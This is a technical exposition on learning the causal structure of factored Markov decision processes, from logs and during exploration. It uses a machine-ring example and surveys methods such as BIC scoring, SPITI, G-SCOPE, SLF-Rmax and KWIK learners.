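A log that skips steps can hide even the ring's simple structure. Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization*, give exact rules for what happens when the log records only every u-th step. One variable becomes a parent of another if a path of exactly u edges leads from the first to the second. Two variables also become dependent within the same recorded step if some variable leads to both by paths of equal length, shorter than u.

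With u = 2, machine 2 joins machines 3 and 4 as a parent of machine 4. If all ten machines are up and nobody reboots any of them, machine 4 is up two steps later with probability 0.78, compared with 0.64 if machine 2 is down at the start. With u = 9, every machine has all ten as parents, so the structure is no longer sparse.

Neighbouring machines also become dependent within a recorded step. With all ten machines up at the start, as before, machine 4 is up two steps later with probability 0.82 if machine 3 is up then, and 0.67 if machine 3 is down. Both machines' states depend on whether machine 3 failed in the unrecorded step. Multiplying their separate probabilities of being up gives a 61% chance that both are up, but the true chance is 64%.

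The extra parents can be misleading for control. Hyttinen and colleagues give an example in which slow data suggest that controlling one variable requires intervening on two others, when intervening on one of them is enough. In the ring, keeping machine 3 up at every step protects machine 4 from any trouble at machine 2. But if the administrator can act only at the recorded steps, the slower graph is the relevant one and its extra parents matter.

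When a log skips steps, it is often impossible to recover the original graph. For example, in one system of two machines, each machine keeps its own status with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. In another, each machine copies the other machine's status with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the opposite. After two steps, each machine in either system has its original status with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, independently of the other machine, so the two systems can't be told apart from a log of every second step.

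The best a learner can do is list every graph that fits. Hyttinen and colleagues proved that deciding whether any graph matches the directed edges of a slow graph is NP-complete for each u of 2 or more, but their solver could handle sparse graphs of up to 65 variables within an hour at u = 2. Later versions handle more than 100. The problem is serious in brain imaging, where scanners take a picture every one to three seconds while neurons interact within milliseconds. In *Causal Graph Recovery in Neuroimaging through Answer Set Programming*, Abavisani, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025) found sets of about 50 candidate graphs in simulations and left the final choice to an expert.

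### Effects within a single step

If one machine's crash can bring down another before the next record, the graph needs edges between next-step variables, and time order no longer gives their direction. Suppose machines A and B each depend on both of their current states, and their next states A' and B' are also dependent. For any current state and action,

$$P(A', B') = P(A')\,P(B' \mid A') = P(B')\,P(A' \mid B')$$

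A model in which A's crash causes B's can therefore match any data that the reverse model can.

Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are called Markov equivalent. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, showed that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same "vee structures", in which two variables with no edge between them both point to a third. Loranchet and Assaad (2025), in *Orientability of Causal Relations in Time Series using Summary Causal Graphs*, apply this to time series, where time order directs every edge from one step to the next, so only same-step edges can remain undirected.

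Edges from the previous step can sometimes also reveal the direction of an edge within a step. Suppose machines 3 and 4 of the ring are dependent within a step, and machine 2 is a parent of machine 3 but not of machine 4. If machine 3's crash brings down machine 4, then machine 2's current state helps predict machine 4's next state, even with the current states of machines 3 and 4 held fixed, but it doesn't help if machine 4's crash brings down machine 3. This test can't determine the direction between A and B, because they have the same parents in the previous step.

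Same-step effects also make ordinary parents harder to identify. Shojaie and Chen (2024), in *Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs From Partial Orderings*, analysed two simple tests that are both correct when there are no same-step effects. The first holds all the other current variables fixed, as above. If machine 3's crash brings down machine 4, this test wrongly identifies machine 2 as a parent of machine 4, although machine 2 affects machine 4 only through machine 3. The second test also holds the other machines' *next* values fixed. It fails when machine 4's crash brings down machine 3. If machine 3 has crashed although machine 2 was up, machine 4's crash is a likely cause, so machines 2 and 4 become dependent.

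A planner doesn't need to know the direction of the undirected edges, because equivalent graphs can represent the same P(s' | s, a) and it can obtain the same policy from any of them. The direction matters only if someone introduces a new kind of action, such as a switch that isolates machine 3 partway through a step.

### Faithfulness

Many methods for learning graphs assume that the data are faithful, meaning that every conditional independence in them follows from the graph. This assumption rules out effects that cancel each other exactly.

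Suppose machine 4 stays up with probability 0.6, plus 0.2 if machine 3 is up and minus 0.4 if the load is heavy. A load balancer makes the load heavy 75% of the time when machine 3 is up and 25% of the time when it is down. On average, machine 4 then stays up with probability 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 when machine 3 is up and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 when it is down. A test that ignores the load will therefore miss machine 3's effect of 0.2, which a test that holds the load fixed will detect.

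Whether a learner needs faithfulness depends on its tests. With full coverage, a test that holds *all* the other current variables fixed doesn't need it, because the uniqueness proof doesn't use it. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) uses this test but still assumes faithfulness, which takes the place of coverage by ruling out cases like the two machines that are always equal. Tests that condition on fewer variables need some form of faithfulness. *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (2020), for example, assumes a version that concerns only linked variables.

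The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) explains that the parameter values that produce it have zero volume among all possible values, for both Gaussian and discrete models. This is less reassuring for systems under control, because a load balancer or thermostat is designed to cancel disturbances, so a good one will bring the system close to a violation.

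### How many visits a real difference takes

Identifiability assumes unlimited data, but a finite log may be too short to detect a parent with a small effect. Suppose a machine stays up with probability 0.90 when a candidate parent is up and 0.85 when it is down. To tell these probabilities apart, the learner needs to estimate each to within 0.025. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this, with a failure probability of 0.05 per estimate, after ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 0.025²) ≈ 2,950 visits to each of the two contexts. By the same bound, telling 0.90 from 0.89 takes 25 times as many visits, about 73,800 per context.

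A learner can identify a parent from its effect in just one pair of contexts, which makes the task much easier in the ring. When a machine is down, its left neighbour changes the chance of recovery only from 0.05 to 0.09, and detecting this takes about 4,600 visits to each context. When the machine is up, the neighbour changes the chance of staying up from 0.5 to 0.9, and 46 visits to each context are enough.

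However, holding all the other machines fixed makes each context very rare. If all 11,264 combinations of state and action were equally common, 46 visits to a particular one would take about 518,000 steps. A test that fixes only the action and the states of machines 3 and 4 has 44 contexts and would need about 2,000 steps. Practical methods therefore condition on fewer variables, which means they have to assume faithfulness.

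Near-cancellation then becomes a problem too. If the load is heavy 74% of the time instead of 75% when machine 3 is up, the cancellation is no longer exact, but the remaining difference is only 0.004. A test that ignores the load would need about 461,000 visits to each context to detect it, compared with 184 if the load is held fixed. Near-violations of faithfulness are not rare. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) measured the share of parameter space they occupy in linear models, and found in simulations that it rises significantly as the graph gains cycles (ignoring edge directions). *Strong Faithfulness* concludes that a guarantee for finite data needs something close to a minimum size for every real dependence.

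### Predicting and intervening

In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) distinguish between "seeing" what usually accompanies an action and "doing", which concerns what the action causes. In an MDP whose full state is recorded, the two coincide if whoever chose the actions used only that state and perhaps independent randomness. P(s' | s, a) is then the same under every policy, although a new policy may visit states that are missing from the log.

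When these conditions fail, a graph can predict the log perfectly and still mislead a planner. Testing it on held-out records won't reveal the error, because they come from the same policy. In the air-conditioner example, the false edge implies that keeping machine 2 up would let machine 8 stay up with probability 0.85. But if the administrator keeps machine 2 up by constantly rebooting it, its status no longer carries information about the air conditioner. Machine 8 then stays up with probability 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.80, the same as before.

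Caron and colleagues tested this kind of failure in a small simulation. An agent operated a door, and a light gave a noisy indication of whether the door was open. The reward depended only on the door. They trained three agents: one with no model of the environment, one with an ordinary neural model, and one that first learned a causal graph. All three earned about 19 per episode. When the experimenters held the light at a constant value, the first two earned 17.6 and 17.0, while the third still earned 19.1. When they reversed the light's relation to the door, the first two fell to 9.6 and 1.3. Because the light was noisy, every combination of door and light could in principle occur, so the graph was identifiable and unlimited data would have shown that the light was irrelevant to the reward. The first two agents failed because their training data contained too few of the informative combinations.

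Randomising actions breaks any link between the action and unrecorded causes, which is why a coin toss gives the correct effect of price in the shipping example. It also creates combinations that a fixed rule never produces. If the thermostat does the opposite of its usual rule at 5% of steps, all four rows of its table will receive data, although collecting 2,950 visits to "cold, heater off" would take about 59,000 cold steps.

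Random actions can also test whether one state variable affects another. The administrator could toss a coin to decide whether to reboot machine 2 or do nothing. A reboot brings machine 2 up regardless of the air conditioner. If machine 8 is up equally often one step later with and without the reboot, the edge from machine 2 to machine 8 is false. To separate the effects of machines 6 and 7, the administrator can wait until both are down and then reboot only machine 6. With probability 0.95, the next state has machine 6 up and machine 7 down, a combination missing from the original log. If no available action can change one of two such variables without changing the other, randomising the actions will not separate their effects.

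## Learning the parents from a fixed data set

A learner that has only a log can't randomise anything, so it has to choose the parents by statistics. Take machine 4 of the ring and suppose the log contains 1,200 steps on which the administrator rebooted nothing, spread evenly over the states of the ten machines. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the observed frequencies match the true probabilities exactly:

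| Machine 3 now | Machine 4 now | Records | Machine 4 up next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| down | down | 300 | 15 |
| up | down | 300 | 27 |
| down | up | 300 | 150 |
| up | up | 300 | 270 |

If the learner knows that machine 4 has two parents, there are 45 candidate pairs. Statisticians have two classical ways to choose among them.

### Testing for independence

The first way is to ask, for each pair, whether any other machine still makes a difference once the pair is held fixed. The pair {4, 7} fails if machine 3 does. Consider the 600 records in which machine 4 was up. It stayed up in 420 of them, so if machine 3 were irrelevant, we would expect about 210 of these in each half of the records. The log has 270 and 150. Pearson's chi-square statistic adds up the squared gaps, each divided by the expected count:

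$$X^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}} = 2 \times \frac{60^2}{210} + 2 \times \frac{60^2}{90} \approx 114$$

The second term comes from the records in which machine 4 went down. For an irrelevant machine, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty, so machine 3 clearly matters. In the 600 records where machine 4 was down, the same calculation gives 3.7, which is below 3.84, so the test would miss the effect.

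To accept the correct pair {3, 4}, the learner must find no effect from any of the other eight machines. With one test per machine at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%. Raising the threshold to 7.88, which an irrelevant machine exceeds one time in 200, cuts that chance to 4% but makes weak parents harder to detect.

### Scoring each candidate set

The second way is to give every candidate set a score for how badly it fits the data, plus a penalty for its size. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) of a parent set U is

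$$\mathrm{BIC}(U) = -\sum_{c,v} N(c,v) \ln \frac{N(c,v)}{N(c)} \;+\; \frac{\ln N}{2} \times (\text{free numbers in the table})$$

where c runs over the contexts that U defines, v over the next values, and N is the number of records. Lower is better. (Some authors reverse the sign or double everything.) With 1,200 records, each free number costs 3.5. The scores for machine 4 are as follows, assuming that each irrelevant machine improves the fit by the small amount that chance alone would typically produce:

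| Candidate parents | Misfit | Penalty | BIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {3, 4} | 456 | 14 | 470 |
| {4, 7} | 518 | 14 | 532 |
| {3, 7} | 768 | 14 | 782 |
| {7, 8} | 798 | 14 | 812 |
| {4} | 519 | 7 | 526 |
| {3, 4, 7} | 454 | 28 | 482 |

All 45 pairs have the same penalty, so the best pair is the one that fits best. The penalty matters when comparing sets of different sizes. The set {3, 4, 7} fits slightly better than {3, 4}, as any set that adds a parent will, but the improvement is smaller than the added penalty for the four extra numbers.

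Choosing parents by BIC score amounts to a likelihood-ratio test. BIC adds machine 7 to {3, 4} only if the likelihood-ratio statistic is at least 4 ln N, or about 28. If machine 7 is not a true parent, the statistic is approximately chi-square distributed and reaches that value about once in 95,000 tries. The threshold rises as the data set grows, so false parents eventually disappear, whereas a test at a fixed 5% level keeps admitting them at the same rate.

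Bayesian scores have no explicit penalty for table size. They measure how probable the data are under a parent set when the unknown probabilities are averaged out. If every up-probability is equally likely beforehand, the score for a two-valued variable is

$$P(\text{data} \mid U) = \prod_{c} \frac{N(c,\text{up})!\; N(c,\text{down})!}{(N(c)+1)!}$$

Suppose there are only 20 records with machine 4 up, ten for each status of machine 3, and machine 4 stays up in nine records of one group and five of the other. Splitting on machine 3 gives a score of 1/304,920, and not splitting gives 1/813,960, so the data favour the split by a factor of 2.7. If machine 7 divides the same 20 records into two groups of ten, and machine 4 stays up in seven of each, splitting on machine 7 lowers the score by a factor of 2.1. A larger table spreads its probability over more possibilities, so it scores lower unless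 the extra detail helps predict the outcome. The learner can also multiply the score by a factor below one for each parent, as the network-learning program *BNfinder* does.

### Why each machine can be treated separately

The product formula turns the log-likelihood of the data set into a sum with one term per variable, and each term depends only on that variable's parents. The BIC penalty splits the same way. If nothing else links the choices of parents, the learner can find the best network by solving ten small problems, one per variable.

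In a general Bayesian network, the arrows must not form a cycle. Making A a parent of B therefore rules out making B a parent of A, and the choice of parents for one variable can affect the choices for all the others. Chickering (1996), in *Learning Bayesian Networks is NP-Complete*, proved that learning the structure is NP-complete for a standard Bayesian score with a limit on the number of parents. Chickering, Heckerman and Meek (2004), in *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard*, showed that the problem remains hard even when the data set is large enough for a consistent score to favour the simplest correct structure. *A Simple Approach for Finding the Globally Optimal Bayesian Network Structure* presents an exact method that handles just over 30 variables.

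If variables in the same time step don't depend on each other, every arrow in a factored MDP runs from a variable in the current step to one in the next, so there can be no cycles. Dojer (2006) used this fact in *Learning Bayesian Networks Does Not Have to Be NP-Hard* to give an exact algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of variables. The algorithm goes through candidate parent sets in order of size and stops when the penalty for the next size is at least as large as the best total score so far, since no larger set can then have a better score.

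According to *BNfinder*, the polynomial bound for a score nearly identical to BIC has an exponent of log_W N, where W is the number of values per variable and N is the number of records. The exponent is about 10 for our 1,200 records and grows as records are added. For machine 4, the best score is 470, while the penalty is 454 for seven parents and 908 for eight, so the algorithm would check every set of up to seven machines. In a ring of a hundred machines, each machine has 16 billion sets of size seven alone. A learner that knows m = 2 has 4,950 pairs to check per machine. Removing the acyclicity constraint lets us learn each machine's parents separately, but each of these problems is easy only when m is small.

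Same-step arrows bring the constraint back. *BNfinder* avoids it in that case by asking the user for a partial order of the variables.

### More candidates need little more data

How much data does it take to pick the right set out of k candidates? Suppose for simplicity that the learner already has the correct local table for each candidate and picks the one that gives the log the highest likelihood. Let p be the true distribution of machine 4's next value in a given state and q the one that a wrong candidate predicts. The wrong candidate wins only if the likelihood ratio, the product of q/p over the records, is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, applied to the square root of that product, the probability of this is at most

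$$\rho^N, \qquad \text{where } \rho = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{v} \sqrt{p(v)\,q(v)}\Big]$$

and the expectation is over the states in the log. With k candidates, the union bound keeps the total failure probability below δ once

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{\ln(1/\rho)}$$

For machine 4, the wrong pairs that are hardest to reject contain machine 4 and an irrelevant machine, such as {4, 7}, and have ρ ≈ 0.986. With δ = 0.05, about 485 records are enough to choose among 45 pairs. A hundred-machine ring has 4,950 pairs, 110 times as many, but about 820 records are enough to choose among them, only 1.7 times as many.

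This relies on the even spread of states. If machine 7 nearly always had the same status as machine 3, ρ would be close to 1 and the learner would need far more records. Filling in the tables also takes data, but the amount hardly depends on the number of candidates. Beretta (2025), in *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions*, shows how the two data requirements combine in a related problem, learning a distribution over d two-valued variables whose probabilities depend on only m of them. Up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on accuracy, the number of samples needed grows like 2^m + log d. The first term comes from filling in the table and the second from finding the variables. Earlier fast algorithms needed the product of the two terms.

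### Exclusive-or and the cost of searching

Beretta's algorithm still takes on the order of d^m steps, because it checks sets of m variables one at a time. A greedy search, which starts with no parents and repeatedly adds the variable that most improves the fit, would be much faster. It works on the ring, where it adds machine 4's own status first, then machine 3's, and stops after about 20 comparisons.

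If machine 4 is replaced by a noisy exclusive-or, the new device comes on with probability 0.9 when exactly one of machines 3 and 7 is up, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. If the states in the log are evenly spread, the device comes on half the time whether machine 3 is up or down, and the same holds for machine 7. Each parent alone looks as irrelevant as the other eight machines, so greedy search has no reason to add either one, but a check of all 45 pairs finds them immediately.

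The generalisation to m parents is parity, which depends on whether an odd number of them are up. Any m − 1 of the parents together give no information about the parity. With a hundred variables, there are 75 million candidate sets of five parents and 17 trillion of ten.

Without noise, Gaussian elimination finds the parents in polynomial time, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Each record gives a linear equation, modulo 2, in d unknowns that are 1 for parents and 0 for everything else. With noise, this fails because elimination adds equations together. If each equation is independently wrong 10% of the time, the sum of 20 is wrong 49.4% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss.

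The best known algorithms for sparse noisy parity take about d^(0.8m) steps, and *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that no known algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than linearly in m. The bottleneck is computation rather than data, since *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (2015) gives an algorithm with roughly the same running time that needs only on the order of m log d examples at a fixed noise level.

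The noisy parity problem can be written as a factored MDP in which d variables take fresh random values at every step and one more variable is the noisy parity of an unknown subset of them. Finding that variable's parents from a log means solving the noisy parity problem, so a method that did this quickly for every factored MDP would be a breakthrough in learning theory.

Arbitrary functions of m variables have been almost as stubborn, even without noise. Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio (2003), in *Learning Juntas*, got the exponent down from m to about 0.7m for evenly spread inputs, and Beretta gives 0.6m as the current record. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, has now tied the difficulty to learning with errors, a problem on which much of modern cryptography rests. If that problem takes exponential time, no algorithm can learn every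 function of log d out of d variables in time

$$d^{\,o\left(\log d/(\log\log d)^2\right)}$$

which is close to the d^O(log d) that exhaustive search needs. The result holds even for a learner that only has to predict well and never names the parents. It concerns learners that must succeed for every distribution of inputs, though, so it doesn't settle the evenly spread case. Nor does it make the ring hard, since with m fixed at 2, exhaustive search is cheap.

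The test that holds all the other machines fixed detects exclusive-or without searching over sets of machines, which saves computation. With a hundred machines, however, it needs more data than anyone could collect.

Greedy search can also find the parents if the log is uneven. If machine 3 is up 80% of the time, independently of machine 7, the device comes on with probability 0.26 when machine 7 is up and 0.74 when it is down, so greedy search finds machine 7 immediately. Logs from well-run systems are often uneven in this way. But the effect of each parent shrinks as the number of parents grows. With ten parents, each up 80% of the time, a single parent changes the probability by only 0.008.

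### Trees instead of tables

As with the coffee robot, a decision tree can be smaller than a table when a dependence holds only in certain contexts. A tree for machine 4 can test the state of the machine's neighbour in only those branches where it is useful.

*Learning the Structure of Factored Markov Decision Processes in Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Degris, Sigaud and Wuillemin, 2006) introduced SPITI, which learns one such tree for each variable and action. Every tree starts as a single leaf. At each leaf, SPITI picks the variable with the highest chi-square value for the records there and splits on it if that value exceeds a threshold. The variables that appear in the tree are the parents. With the threshold of 7.88 and the 1,200 records above, the tree for machine 4 would split on machine 4 itself and then, only in the "up" branch, on machine 3, giving three leaves instead of four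 rows. The split in the "down" branch would need about 2,600 records.

*Chi-square Tests Driven Method for Learning the Structure of Factored MDPs*, a companion paper by the same three researchers that went online in 2012, tests how much the threshold matters. They built models from the same random 4,000-step logs at different thresholds. On two fairly predictable problems, a high threshold at least halved the size of the model and made the policy only slightly worse. On a problem with eight two-valued variables and a lot of noise, it cut the model from over 9,000 nodes to under 300 and improved the policy. A low threshold lets the tree split on chance patterns in the data, and each false split leaves fewer records for estimating the probabilities below it.

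In another experiment, SPITI acted and learned at the same time, choosing a random action 10% of the time. The larger task was a factory-planning problem with 17 binary variables and 14 actions, or 1.8 million state-action pairs. SPITI reached a near-optimal policy after about 2,000 steps, with fewer than 700 nodes. Dyna-Q, which keeps a flat table, only began to improve after 4,000 steps and had stored about 2,500 entries by then. On a coffee-delivery problem with six variables, the two did about equally well.

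SPITI has no guarantee, and because it chooses splits greedily, it would fail on a balanced exclusive-or. This does not matter in these problems because enough of their variables have a visible effect on their own.

A learned network can also show which variables a planner can ignore. The planner needs only the variables that affect the reward, their parents, the parents of those, and so on. If ten machines stood in a one-way line and only machine 5 earned a reward, the planner could ignore machines 6 to 10. Kroon and Whiteson (2009), in *Automatic Feature Selection for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, applied this idea to a simulated stock-trading task. Their agent reliably found the smallest sufficient set of variables, and using it improved performance and reduced the computation needed for planning. *Sample Efficient Feature Selection for Factored MDPs* (Guo and Brunskill,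 2017) adds that, under mild assumptions, the amount of data needed can depend only on how many parents the necessary variables have, so an irrelevant variable with a dozen parents would not increase it.

### Judging a new policy from old data

Suppose the administrator's manager wants to know how a new reboot policy would perform before anyone tries it. Estimating its value from a log that a different policy produced is called off-policy evaluation. Hallak, Schnitzler and colleagues (2015), in *Off-policy Model-based Learning under Unknown Factored Dynamics*, do this with an algorithm called G-SCOPE, which learns the parents greedily and then simulates the new policy in the learned model. For each variable, it works as follows:

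1. Start with no parents.
2. For every other candidate, find the largest L1 change that adding it makes to the predicted distribution in any context, looking only at contexts with enough visits.
3. Add the candidate with the largest change if that change exceeds a threshold, and go back to step 2.
4. Stop when no change is large enough or no context has enough visits.

The last rule makes the size of the model depend on the amount of data, so G-SCOPE selects only a few strong parents when the log is short.

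The analysis needs three assumptions. First, while any strong parents are missing, at least one of them must look better than every non-parent. Second, once all the strong parents have been added, non-parents must have little effect. Third, a variable that looks weak must not become important after another is added. Exclusive-or violates this third assumption. Hallak and colleagues believe that many real problems approximately satisfy all three.

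Their error bound also contains a mismatch term, the ratio of how often the new policy and the old one visit each parent context. Comparing visits to parent contexts is much less demanding than comparing visits to complete states. In the ring, a new policy can spend its time in states that never appear in the log, as long as the log includes the combinations of states that each machine and its neighbour go through under that policy.

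The bound's numerical value is of little use because it grows with the square of the horizon. With 20 binary variables, up to four parents each, and a horizon of 200 steps, guaranteeing the value to within 10% of its maximum would require over 10 trillion visits per context, even if the log matched the new policy perfectly.

The experiments went far better than that. They compared G-SCOPE with a learner that knew the parents and with two methods that build no model, one that reweights the logged rewards and one that splices pieces of logged trajectories together:

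| Problem | Size | Trajectories in the log | Result for G-SCOPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi (fetch and deliver a passenger) | 500 states | up to 2,000 | About as accurate as with known parents |
| Random factored MDPs | 20 two-valued variables, 1 to 4 parents | 20 and 200 | Slightly worse than with known parents, much better than the model-free methods |
| Space Invaders | 1,024 bits of game memory | 40 and 200 | Much better than the model-free methods |

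With very few Taxi trajectories, G-SCOPE beat even the learner that knew the parents, because it could use a simpler model than the true one. On Space Invaders, where nobody knows the parents or whether the product formula holds, the two model-free methods did no better than always predicting a value of zero. They are therefore weak baselines, and the averages there come from only five runs. Both policies chose every action with some probability in every state, so these experiments give little evidence about logs from a deterministic policy.

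### Changing a policy without making it worse

In safe policy improvement, the learner must return a policy that, with high probability, is at least about as good as the one that produced the data. A simple method called baseline bootstrapping keeps the old policy's action probabilities where there are too few data and optimises only the rest.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments* (Simão and Spaan, 2019) adapts this to factored MDPs with known parents. Its algorithm uses factored Rmax's rule for which state-action pairs count as known, so a pair can be known even if the state and action never occurred together. This matters most when the old policy is deterministic, because a flat learner can never recommend an action in a state where nobody has tried it. On an eight-machine ring whose administrator always took the second-best action, only the factored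 algorithms found any improvement.

On Taxi, they compared the policies learned from 50 trajectories over 1,000 repetitions:

| Method | Average return | Worst 1% of runs below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old policy | −25.9 | −27.1 |
| Flat, safe | −24.4 | −26.5 |
| Factored, safe | −5.9 | −9.7 |
| Flat, no safeguard | −16.4 | −27.2 |
| Factored, no safeguard | 5.6 | −4.7 |

The factored learner without a safeguard did best here, even in its bad runs. It sometimes returned a policy worse than the old one, but only with a handful of trajectories. So at 50 trajectories the factored model had removed most of that risk, and the safeguard mainly reduced reward.

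The safety theorem gives no useful guarantee for these runs. It allows the new policy to fall short by 4εV_max/(1 − γ), minus the improvement the model predicts, where ε is the model's L1 error and V_max is the highest possible value. At their discount factor of 0.99, that allowance exceeds V_max unless ε is below 0.0025. By their formula, reaching that accuracy would take over 300 million visits to each context of the ten-machine ring. On the eight-machine ring they used a threshold of 10 visits, which they found by searching for the lowest one that kept the results safe. A user without a simulator could not do this search.

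In a second paper from the same year, *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement*, Simão and Spaan dropped the assumption that the parents are known and required only an upper limit on their number. They tried two existing ways of choosing the parents. One accepts a candidate set if combining it with any other candidate leaves the predictions nearly unchanged. The other, called k-meteorologists, compares candidates in pairs on the records where their predictions differ. After a set number of disagreements, it discards the candidate with the larger squared error.

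K-meteorologists suits a fixed log because the learner never has to guess between candidate parent sets that predict the data equally well. In the earlier log, machines 6 and 7 always had the same status, so {6, 8} and {7, 8} predicted machine 8 equally well and the algorithm would never discard either. The two candidates give different predictions for a state in which only one of machines 6 and 7 is up. The algorithm then returns "I don't know", and the learner keeps the old policy's action probabilities in that state.

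On a stock-trading problem with three sectors of two stocks each, the learner that knew the parents needed about 50 trajectories to find the optimal policy. The k-meteorologists version, which had to learn them, needed 200, or four times as many, and a flat learner, which ignored the structure, needed 10,000, or 200 times as many. The proportions were similar on a nine-machine ring. On Taxi, which has only four variables and factors poorly, learning the parents was slightly worse than using a flat model. These figures again depend on settings that Simão and Spaan tuned for each problem.

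Some later work has moved from factored states to factored actions. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) improves estimates of a new policy's value by splitting each action into components, but it needs the split to be given. *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics* (2025) uses a similar split to learn a policy, and analyses how much data this saves when the components' effects do not interact.

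## Learning the parents while exploring: sample-complexity guarantees

A learner that controls the reboots can collect the records that a fixed log lacks. Factored Rmax does this by planning as if rarely visited contexts were highly rewarding, but it must already know the parents, because they define the contexts. Diuk, Littman and Strehl point out in *Efficient exploration and learning of structure in factored-state MDPs* that the earlier algorithms with efficiency guarantees all had this limitation.

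### Comparing a candidate set with larger ones

*Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs* (Strehl, Diuk and Littman, 2007) removed this limitation for a learner that acts in one long run without resets. Its algorithm, SLF-Rmax, needs only an upper limit m on the number of parents. It uses the fact that adding irrelevant variables to the true parents doesn't change the predicted distribution.

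Suppose the records so far are evenly spread over the states of the ring, and on the current step nobody reboots anything, machine 3 is down and the other machines are up. The true parent pair for machine 4, {3, 4}, predicts that it stays up with probability 0.5, and adding machines 7 and 8 doesn't change this. The wrong pair {4, 7} predicts 0.7, an average over records with machine 3 up and records with machine 3 down. Adding machines 8 and 9 leaves the prediction at 0.7, but adding the pair {3, 4} lowers it to 0.5, which shows that {4, 7} is wrong.

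The learner doesn't know which union contains the true parents, so it checks them all. In outline, SLF-Rmax works as follows for each machine and action:

1. Keep counts for every candidate pair and for the union of every two pairs.
2. In the current state, compare each pair's prediction with the predictions of its unions, using only contexts with at least n visits.
3. If some pair has enough data and agrees with all its unions to within a tolerance, use its prediction.
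4. If no pair passes, treat the machine's next value as unknown, so that factored Rmax explores this state and action.

A wrong pair that passes still predicts accurately in the current state. It agrees with one of its unions that contains the true parents, and that union is accurate, so the learner can predict well without identifying the parents.

Diuk, Li and Leffler (2009), in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning*, give the cost of this search, in "unknown" answers, as

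$$O\left(\frac{k^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{k}{\delta}\right)$$

where k is the number of candidate sets. Since k grows like d^m, the cost grows like d^(2m). The square reflects the number of unions, about k²/2. In the ring, there are 210 sets of four machines with 16 contexts each, or 3,360 contexts for every machine and action.

For the steps above, this count is higher than necessary. The true pair passes once its own unions have enough visits, so every "unknown" answer must add a visit to one of those unions. For machine 4, these unions have only 28 × 16 = 448 contexts. In general, at most k × W^(2m) contexts need to be filled, a bound that grows with k instead of k².

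### Predict accurately or return "I don't know"

The rule in step 4 is an instance of a more general idea. Li, Littman and Walsh, in *Knows What It Knows*, introduced the "knows what it knows" (KWIK) framework in 2008 for learners whose own actions influence the data they see. A KWIK problem fixes an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ in advance. At each step the environment chooses an input in any way at all, and the learner either predicts the probability of an outcome or returns "I don't know". It sees the outcome only in the second case. With probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run, two things must hold:

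- Every prediction is within ε of the true probability.
- The number of "I don't know" answers stays below a bound that is polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

Ordinary statistical guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same source as the training data, which fails for a learner that keeps changing its policy. Confident mistakes can also persist during exploration. If the administrator's model wrongly predicts that leaving machines 6 and 7 down is disastrous, the planner will avoid those states and collect no data to correct the error.

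When the parents are known, a KWIK learner for one machine returns "I don't know" until the current context has been visited n times, and then predicts the observed frequency. Factored Rmax in effect runs one such learner for each variable. The earlier "earn or learn" argument needs only a limit on the number of "I don't know" answers. If the learners together give at most B of them, the expected number of poor runs is at most about B × H/ε. Structure learning therefore reduces to finding a KWIK learner that works when the parents are unknown.

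### The k-meteorologists algorithm

Diuk and colleagues describe someone who moves to a new town and must work out which of k weather forecasters to trust. The forecasters give probabilities of rain, but the newcomer sees only whether it rained. In the ring, each of the 45 candidate pairs corresponds to a forecaster for machine 4.

Squared error provides a way to compare them. Let p be the true probability of an outcome z, which is 0 or 1, and let h be a forecast. Then

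$$\mathbb{E}\left[(h - z)^2\right] = (h-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term is the same for every forecaster, so the true probability has the smallest expected error. When machine 3 is down and machine 4 is up, the expected error is 0.25 for the pair {3, 4} and 0.29 for the pair {4, 7}.

In the adaptive version of the problem, the forecasters have to learn their predictions too. Each candidate pair fills in its own local table and returns "I don't know" for contexts with too few visits. At each step the algorithm does one of three things:

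- If any remaining candidate returns "I don't know", the algorithm returns it too and uses the outcome to update that candidate's table.
- If all the predictions lie within ε of one another, it returns the midpoint of the highest and lowest.
- Otherwise it returns "I don't know" and observes the outcome. For every two candidates whose predictions differ by at least ε/2, it adds one to their count of disagreements and updates the difference between their total squared errors. When the count reaches a threshold, it discards the candidate with the larger total.

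The threshold needs to be only of order (1/ε²) ln(k/δ). This is less obvious than it looks, because forecasts that differ by g have expected errors that differ by only g², which suggests a cost of 1/g⁴. But the outcome can change the difference between the two squared errors by at most 2g, so the noise shrinks along with the signal. If one forecast is exactly right, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the wrong one has the smaller total after N disagreements by

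$$\exp\left(-\frac{2(Ng^2)^2}{N(2g)^2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{Ng^2}{2}\right)$$

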